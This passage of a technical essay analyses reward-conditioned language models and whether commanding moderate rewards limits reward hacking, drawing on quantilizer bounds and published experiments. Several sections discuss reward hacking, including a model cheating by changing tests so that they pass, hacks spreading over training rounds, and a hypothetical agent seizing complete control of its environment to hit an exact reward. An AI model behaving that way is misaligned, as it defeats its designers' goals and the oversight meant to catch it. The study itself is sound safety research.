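Wang and colleagues avoid the offset by training their reward model to predict the ratings directly. Adding 2 to every score for one prompt would then increase the loss, so the ratings fix the zero point. A command of 3 means a response that people would rate 3, which is the fair answer about eggs and the strong answer about black holes. The drawback is the amount of annotation required. HelpSteer2 needed at least three people to rate each response, and its developers excluded about half of all the annotations they collected.

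Ranking the responses to each prompt also removes the offset, because adding the same number to all their scores leaves their order unchanged. But "middle" then means typical for that prompt, so a command for the middle rank produces the egg answer rated 3 and the black hole answer rated 2. Ranking therefore suits a user who wants average effort on every task, but not one who needs a fixed standard of quality.

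Estimating ranks also requires several responses to every training prompt. If a developer estimates a response's rank from the share of 50 other responses that score lower, the standard error is about seven percentage points for responses near the middle of the ranking. With ten other responses, it is about 16 points.

### Adjusting the command

If a model misses in a consistent way, a developer can measure its response curve and work backward. Suppose that a model gives these average scores over 100 test prompts:

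| Commanded level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average achieved level | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

A user who wants a 3 should command about 2.33, because commanding 2 gives 2.8 on average, commanding 3 gives 3.4, and 3 is a third of the way between those averages. For a 4, the right command is 3.75. If the model accepts only whole numbers, the developer could command level 2 two thirds of the time and level 3 the rest of the time. The average would still be 3, but the individual scores would be more spread out.

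The measurement requires generating and scoring 500 responses, after which each answer takes no more compute than before. If scores at a single command have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of each command's average score is 0.06. Any further training makes the measurement out of date, as with Quark's tokens.

Inverting the curve removes only the average error. In the example, the root mean squared error for a target of 3 falls only from 0.72 to 0.60, because the responses still vary as much as before. Inversion also can't produce an average of 1 or 5, since the curve only runs from 2.4 to 4.4. On a nearly flat curve like the one Yang and Zhang found for HalfCheetah, almost no target can be reached. Because the curve is an average over prompts, the corrected command may still be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

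### Keeping the response nearest the target

A developer can also have the model write several responses, score them and keep the one closest to the target. This reduces the spread as well as the average error. The table continues the example with a target of 3, assuming normally distributed scores and an error-free scorer.

| Method | Average miss | Responses written per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Command 3 | 0.58 | 1 |
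| Command 2.33, from the inverted curve | 0.48 | 1 |
| Command 3, keep the nearest of eight | 0.11 | 8 |
| Command 2.33, keep the nearest of eight | 0.08 | 8 |

Choosing among eight responses reduces the error far more here than inverting the curve, but it requires generating eight times as many responses. Stopping as soon as a response falls within a set tolerance of the target reduces that number. With the corrected command and a tolerance of 0.25, the model would need about three attempts on average.

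This method can sometimes reach levels beyond the ends of the response curve. At its lowest command, the model averages 2.4, but about one response in nine falls within 0.1 of 2. A score within 0.1 of 1 would take about 110 attempts. The number of attempts needed rises quickly as the target moves away from what the model usually writes.

In Malik and colleagues' test, choosing among three stories cut their best model's error by more than half.

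Pei and colleagues apply the same idea to each action in a control task. Their program picks several commands close to the target, generates a candidate action for each and takes the one whose estimated value is nearest the target. They prove that the error depends on how close the candidates come to the target and how accurate the value estimates are. In tests on movement tasks with deliberately reduced high-return data, the program came closer to its targets than other return-conditioned models, and using more candidates reduced the error further.

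For text, the scorer's accuracy sets a similar limit. If one response's true reward is within 0.1 of the target and the scorer is never wrong by more than 0.2, the chosen response can miss by at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. The scorer's error counts twice because it can make the best response look worse and another response look better. Sampling more responses doesn't remove this error. In the example, if the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average true miss would level off at about 0.21 however many responses the model wrote.

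### Training on the size of the miss

Nearest-to-target sampling repeats its cost with every answer. A developer can pay more of the cost in advance by training the model to minimize the distance between command and result. For a commanded level τ and a response y with score R(y), a common objective is

minimize: average of (R(y) − τ)²

This training reduces both the average error and the spread. Similar penalties made models more accurate in tests by Chang and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues. SteerLM 2.0 is also meant to improve accuracy, by giving more weight to responses that fit the command.

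The model has to write and score responses at many levels during training, and Malik and colleagues found that this training can be unstable. It can also lower quality if the penalty outweighs everything else. A developer may therefore start with ordinary finetuning and add the penalty later. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses this order because finetuning alone didn't make a model follow fine differences in style consistently. Its second stage uses PPO and rewards the model for matching the requested intensity, such as "very positive" rather than "positive". One part of the reward scores the whole sentence, and another scores its word choice.

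Yang and Zhang use a weaker penalty. During training, their method changes the commanded return and penalizes the model only if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. If a higher command lowers the value from 300 to 280, the penalty is 20. If the value rises by only 1, there is no penalty, so a nearly flat response curve would satisfy this term. Yang and Zhang nevertheless report much better agreement between target and actual returns than with earlier methods. They also prove that, under idealized assumptions, their model approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the command rises without limit, so an excessive command has the same effect as telling the model to maximize estimated value.

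The distance can also guide a model while it writes, without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues' method edits the model's internal state toward chosen scores on five attributes, but it usually fails to match all five exactly. They started with responses that missed the target and counted how many matched all five scores afterward. On HelpSteer2, the method succeeded in 6.6% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model and target, compared with 2.5% to 5.4% for writing the scores in the prompt. On a set of coding tasks, it succeeded in 17.5% to 30.7% of cases, compared with 2.2% to 9.5% for prompting.

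Matching five scores at once is a strict test. A model that matched each one 60% of the time, independently, would match all five only 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues made exact matches more common, but in the HelpSteer2 tests the average total distance from the target over the five attributes fell by only about 5%, from 2.54 to 2.42 points. It fell by about 21% on the coding tasks.

### Constraining the whole distribution

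Some newer methods set requirements for the distribution of a model's scores instead of commanding a level for each response. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a user request an improvement at any quantile of the reward distribution, such as the 5% quantile, the score that only the worst 5% of responses fall below. The method adds terms to the RLHF reward to enforce the chosen quantiles, and it can do this for several rewards at once. In tests on conversation and code, it improved the targeted part of the distribution while maintaining overall performance.

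A quantile constraint fits into RLHF because it limits an average. Requiring the 5% quantile to be at least 1 means that at most 5% of responses may score below 1. One can enforce this by subtracting the same penalty from the reward of every response that scores below 1, and raising the penalty until at most 5% of responses do. With a penalty of 2, a response that scores 0.9 counts as −1.1, while one that scores 1.1 keeps its full reward.

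Two such limits could hold a model near a middle level. If the 10% quantile were at least 2.5 and the 90% quantile at most 3.5, about 80% of responses would score within half a point of 3. Quantile-Guided Alignment is meant for improvements, though, so it is usually used to raise a lower limit. Changing the level would also presumably require retraining the model, whereas a reward token can be changed with each prompt.

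*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also considers more than an average. It gives different weights to different quantiles of a cost that measures harm, so a developer can make the worst outcomes count more. The resulting models were less harmful than those from two standard methods and about as helpful as those from the safer of the two.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates a model's responses so that their risk, as people would judge it, stays at a level chosen in advance. Lowering that level makes the model more expensive to run, and the cost can grow without bound as the level approaches zero. The model can always meet the chosen level by declining to answer.

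## Can a reward dial set a bounded target?

Commanding a moderate reward can keep a model's output fairly close to its base distribution, because an ideal reward-conditioned model only reweights responses that already occur there. But the output stays closer when the commanded level is more common in that distribution, and a moderate level can be rarer than the top one. There appears to be no published test of whether commanding moderate rewards reduces *reward hacking* (earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) in language models.

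### "Good enough" as a goal

Suppose a user needs only a decent summary and commands a score of 3 out of 5. The lower target is meant to remove the model's incentive to exploit the scorer's mistakes to get a 5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues similarly that a developer using a Decision Transformer can request an exact reward, and so avoid asking for more ability than the model has. Asking for more would add danger without improving the result.

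The idea of a sufficient level is much older. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people calculate the best option in complex situations. He suggested that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one, an approach now called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each one before seeing the next.

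A reward command differs from satisficing in two ways. Simon's seller would accept any offer above his minimum, including $25,000, but a command of 3 excludes responses that score 5. The seller also searches until he finds a good enough offer, while a reward-conditioned model imitates texts with the commanded label. The case for a moderate command must therefore depend on which responses it makes more likely, and by how much.

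That kind of argument comes from work on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximize. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. An agent that maximizes its stock market profits might cause a crash along the way, but a quantilizer would be much less likely to cause one if people rarely use strategies that lead to crashes.

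In his 2022 essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks writes that a reward-conditioned model resembles a satisficer when its commanded reward is fixed, and is a quantilizer when it is told to reach a certain percentile of past rewards. He considers exponential tilting closer to an optimizer.

### How much more likely can a response become?

By Bayes' rule, the probability of response y under command a is P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(a | x). The first factor is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Therefore

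P(y | a, x) ≤ P(y | x) / P(a | x)

The share of base responses with the commanded label limits how much a command can raise the probability of any one response, and a smaller share allows a larger increase. The same limit applies to the total probability of any group of responses, such as all harmful ones.

| Share of base responses with the label | Largest possible increase | Harmful responses, if 0.1% of the base |
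|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | at most 0.2% |
| 20% | 5 times | at most 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 times | at most 10% |

Harmful responses reach the limit only if all of them have the commanded label.

A quantilizer has the same limit. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent choosing from the top fraction q of a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. With error-free labels, commanding the top fifth of responses to a prompt is the same as using a quantilizer with q = 0.2. The limit also applies to average harm. According to MIRI's summary, choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution.

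An unrestrained maximizer has no such limit, since it always chooses the highest-scoring response, however rare.

If the reward is bounded, RLHF with a KL penalty can make no response more than exp(reward range/β) times as likely, which is about 55 times for rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25. This limit is one reason *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends bounded rewards. A reward dial is thus one of several ways to limit this increase, though its limit is easier to interpret because it depends directly on a share of responses.

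### Rare middle levels

The limit doesn't depend on whether a level is high or low. Suppose a model writes programs, and the reward is the percentage of tests that a program passes. Programs often fail almost everything or pass almost everything, so the base distribution might look like this:

| Tests passed | Share of programs | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 45% | 2.2 times |
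| 20–40% | 4% | 25 times |
| 40–60% | 1% | 100 times |
| 60–80% | 5% | 20 times |
| 80–100% | 45% | 2.2 times |

Commanding a middle score as a precaution allows a far larger change here than commanding the top score. The middle band may contain many unusual programs, including ones with deliberate errors.

Bands remove this difference if they hold equal shares of the responses to each prompt. With five such bands, every command has a limit of five. In Quark, however, a band with 20% of the whole pool might have only 1% of the responses to a particular prompt, and its limit there would be 100. A developer could estimate a band's share for a prompt by sampling, but even 300 samples would miss a 1% band about 5% of the time.

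If the limits are equal, it is also unclear why anyone should command the middle band. Carey splits performance into the score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is always a loss and averages k under the base distribution, its average in a band containing a share q of that distribution can't exceed k/q. In the example below, base scores follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5, and the average hidden loss is 0.2.

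| Command | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Middle fifth | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Top fifth | 7.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top 1% | 9.0 | 20.0 | −11.0 |

Commanding the top 1% is dangerous, but commanding the top fifth gives a better guarantee than commanding the middle fifth, which is worse than giving no command. The top fifth is therefore a better choice for someone who knows nothing about where the hidden losses occur.

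### When is the middle safer?

A middle command can reduce harm if harmful responses rarely have middle scores. For a command a,

P(harm | a, x) = P(harm | x) × P(a | harm, x) / P(a | x)

Suppose 1% of base responses are harmful, and 80% of these score in the top fifth and 5% in the middle fifth. An ideal model would write a harmful response 4% of the time under the top command and 0.25% of the time under the middle one. If harmful responses were instead spread evenly over the five bands, the rate would be 1% under every command.

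Some kinds of harm are probably more common among the highest-scoring responses, because a scorer's errors in a response's favor are most likely to appear there. *Take 13*, a 2022 forum post, argues that commanding a score people still regularly achieve should exploit human raters less than commanding the maximum score would. It adds that some exploitation remains and grows as the commanded score becomes more extreme.

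When outcomes depend on chance, there is another reason to command a moderate reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a gambling task in which a Decision Transformer commanded to get a high return chooses a risky gamble over the best safe action, even with unlimited data. Suppose a safe action always earns 3, while a gamble earns 10 or loses 20 with equal probability. An ideal model commanded to earn 10 gambles every time and loses 5 on average, but the same model commanded to earn 3 chooses the safe action.

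What counts as a moderate level depends on the task, however. Suppose 0.1% of attempts at any programming task involve cheating by changing the tests, and these attempts always pass. On an easy task where half of the honest attempts pass, a model commanded to pass cheats about 0.2% of the time. On a hard task where only 0.1% of attempts pass honestly, it cheats half the time.

Commanding the top fifth of attempts at each task would limit cheating to 0.5% even on the hard task, but most of the other attempts would fail. A fixed score gives the user a consistent standard of quality and a percentile gives a consistent limit on how much the output can change, but on hard tasks the user can't have both.

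### Imperfect models and unsafe data

The limit applies only to an ideal learner. The bound Russo proves for success rates also applies to the rate of harmful responses, so an excess loss of 0.02 over a whole response raises the limit from 0.5% to 10.5%. Developers therefore can't use a low training loss as proof that a rare kind of harm stays rare. They would have to sample many responses under each command, or find other evidence.

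A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Reward-conditioned training is a possible answer, but models that ignore their reward tokens or respond to them incorrectly approximate a quantilizer poorly. A model that ignores the token completely at least stays near its base distribution, but it may not if it responds to the token in unexpected ways.

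The base distribution must also be reasonably safe. If 10% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, they could make up half of a 20% band.

Delegation shows how much depends on the base distribution. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is an effective way to get a satisfactory result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. Delegating might not be bizarre for a model trained on records of software agents that routinely hand work to other agents.

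### What happens over repeated rounds?

Training a model on its own output can change the base distribution each round. If every round commands the top fifth of the previous round's output and trains only on the result, the limit grows from 5 to 25 to 125. Quark keeps its old responses, which slows the change, but it also recalculates its bands every round.

Marks discusses a case with 10,000 recorded attempts, one of which is a reward hack with an extremely high score. The model aims for the top 5%, or 500 attempts. He argues that because the other 499 are ordinary, the next model should hack only slightly more often, and people should have time to intervene.

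The arithmetic supports him for the first round, but hacks spread quickly after that. Suppose each round replaces all 10,000 attempts, the model learns perfectly, and hacks always score highest. The share of hacks under the command is then 0.2% in the first new round, 4% in the second, 80% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Someone who checked 100 random attempts would have an 18% chance of seeing a hack in the first new round and 98% in the second.

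Marks also suggests keeping a fixed proportion of human examples, such as half. If those examples contain no hacks, the shares become 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%. This gives people more warning, but the share of hacks still reaches 100%.

With a fixed score band, by contrast, every response an ideal model writes under the command already has the right label, provided the labels are error-free. Training on those responses and commanding the same band again therefore changes nothing. A hack that scores far above the band never becomes more common under that command, and a hack that scores inside the band keeps its original share of the responses.

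When labels are noisy, relabeling in every round gradually favors the responses that most reliably get the commanded label, including any that get it because the scorer consistently misjudges them. Mistakes can also lead real models to new behavior. Even so, a fixed middle level doesn't drift steadily upward the way a percentile that moves with the data does.

### Reaching a middle score the wrong way

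A score of 3 doesn't specify why a response falls short of 5. It could be a correct but brief answer, a detailed answer with a dangerous error, or a good answer to a request that the model should have refused. If the training data contain all three types, an ideal model conditioned on a score of 3 will sometimes produce each of them.

As on HelpSteer's scales, a middle value suits length and complexity better than quality. For quality, a developer can give every response that is at least acceptable the same label. This is closer to Simon's rule because better responses also satisfy the command. If 60% of base responses qualify, conditioning on that label can make no response more than 1.7 times as likely.

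The "good" token from conditional pretraining already sets a bounded target with a single threshold. A bounded target for quality may therefore need a well-chosen threshold more than an accurate dial with many levels. The threshold still has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, because the model can produce any harmful response that scores above it.

### Side effects over many steps

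A command that limits the change to a factor of five for one response can allow a much larger change when a model acts repeatedly. If an agent applies a 20% band separately to each of ten actions, the limit for the whole sequence is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. A single command for the whole sequence keeps the limit at five, provided the band holds 20% of complete sequences. MIRI likewise warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games.

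Small risks also add up over many uses. If a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a million, a limit of five allows a probability of five in a million per use. A million uses could then cause five catastrophes on average.

Limiting the score doesn't limit effects that the score ignores. An agent commanded to earn exactly $1,000 might do so honestly or by theft, and get the same reward either way. *Aspiration-based agents* are meant to address this by accepting a range of outcomes and using the remaining freedom to choose cautious actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each.

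Their algorithm uses a model of the environment to calculate which totals are still possible after each action. It chooses among actions that keep the target achievable, then adjusts the remaining target after seeing the outcome. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* lists possible safety criteria for these choices, such as an action's novelty and how much it changes the environment.

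Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals fall in the requested range if the goal is achievable and the model of the environment is correct. The guarantee applies only to averages, so individual outcomes can fall outside the range.

*Aspiration-based designs 1* calls the Decision Transformer the closest existing design. But the project's working assumptions rule out single neural networks that learn their own decision rule, including reward-conditioned language models, because researchers couldn't verify that rule in advance.

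A developer could still add a second command for measured side effects. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that several objectives can each act as a safeguard against the others, though they recognize that balancing them is difficult. Each added command also makes the requested combination rarer. If two independent commands each select 20% of responses, only 4% meet both, and the limit rises from five to 25.

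### Making exactness the new maximum

Training a model to minimize (score − command)² is still training it to maximize a reward, which is now the score's closeness to the command. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* uses paperclips to contrast satisficing with maximizing a bounded utility. A satisficer content with an expected total of nine paperclips can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, while an agent that maximizes a bounded utility might obsessively count the ones it has.

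One commenter on Marks's essay describes a more dangerous version, in which an agent could take complete control of its environment and then give up reward until it has exactly the commanded amount. This would hit the target more reliably than an ordinary strategy, which might earn too much or too little.

Marks replied that a reward-conditioned model learns to behave like past attempts that received the commanded reward, not to maximize the probability of receiving it. This is a good answer for ordinary reward-conditioned training, but it doesn't hold once a developer adds a penalty for missing the target.

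Choosing the response nearest the target has a milder form of the same problem. Picking one of n samples can make a response at most n times as likely. If a command can make a response at most five times as likely, and a program then keeps the nearest of eight responses, the combined limit is 40 times.

A tolerance reduces the pressure to hit the target exactly, because all responses within it count equally. A KL penalty also helps if the penalty for missing the target is capped. With a cap of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal model under the training objective makes no response more than 7.4 times as likely as the original model does.

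### Who sets the dial?

A bounded target offers no protection if the operator commands the maximum reward. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users of the Decision Transformer generally set the initial return above the theoretical maximum. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which describes code for putting numeric rewards in GPT-2's prompts, lists the ability to command rewards above the training maximum as a possible benefit.

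*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the Decision Transformer as more dangerous than ordinary RLHF when used carelessly, because a user can easily request a reward far above any in the training data. The probability limit gives no protection there because no base responses reach that level.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the commanded reward or reject values outside an allowed range. Using tokens for reward bands also prevents users from typing a higher number. Neither measure would stop someone who has the model's weights from retraining it to seek higher rewards. Developers also have a commercial reason to choose the top setting if it gives better answers.

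### What have experiments tested?

Carey's experiments come closest to testing the safety argument, although they use simple control tasks and a video game and include no middle bands. In each task, the agent received a score that differed from the designer's real goal:

- In Mountain Car, the score rewarded moving right, while the goal was to finish quickly. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line.
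- In Hopper, the score rewarded leaning forward, while the goal was to stay up and move forward. The maximizing agent leaned over and fell.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but the designer wanted the agent not to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent trapped it there indefinitely.

Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts, with fractions from the top 50% down to the top 1%. All of them did better on the real goal than the maximizers. But only the top 1% quantilizer in Hopper improved substantially on imitating all the human attempts. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

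These results support limiting optimization, but they don't show that a middle score is safer than a high one. Even the best result came from imitating a very small top fraction. *When to use quantilization* lists some conditions for quantilization to help. Outperforming people by a limited factor must be enough for the task, and the score or the demonstrations must contain everything important about what the designer wants. The paper leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

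Marks proposed several more direct tests. In one, researchers would place agents in small simulated worlds where they could damage something permanently or fool their own reward sensor. In another, researchers would use a fixed reward model to train a language model to summarize text, then measure how quickly it begins to write summaries that score well but people dislike. He was most interested in models that aim for a high percentile, but researchers could run the same tests at several fixed levels.

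To isolate the effect of the reward level, such a test should compare bands that contain equal shares of the base responses to each prompt. Otherwise, a middle command might produce more or fewer hacks than the top one only because its band is rarer or more common.
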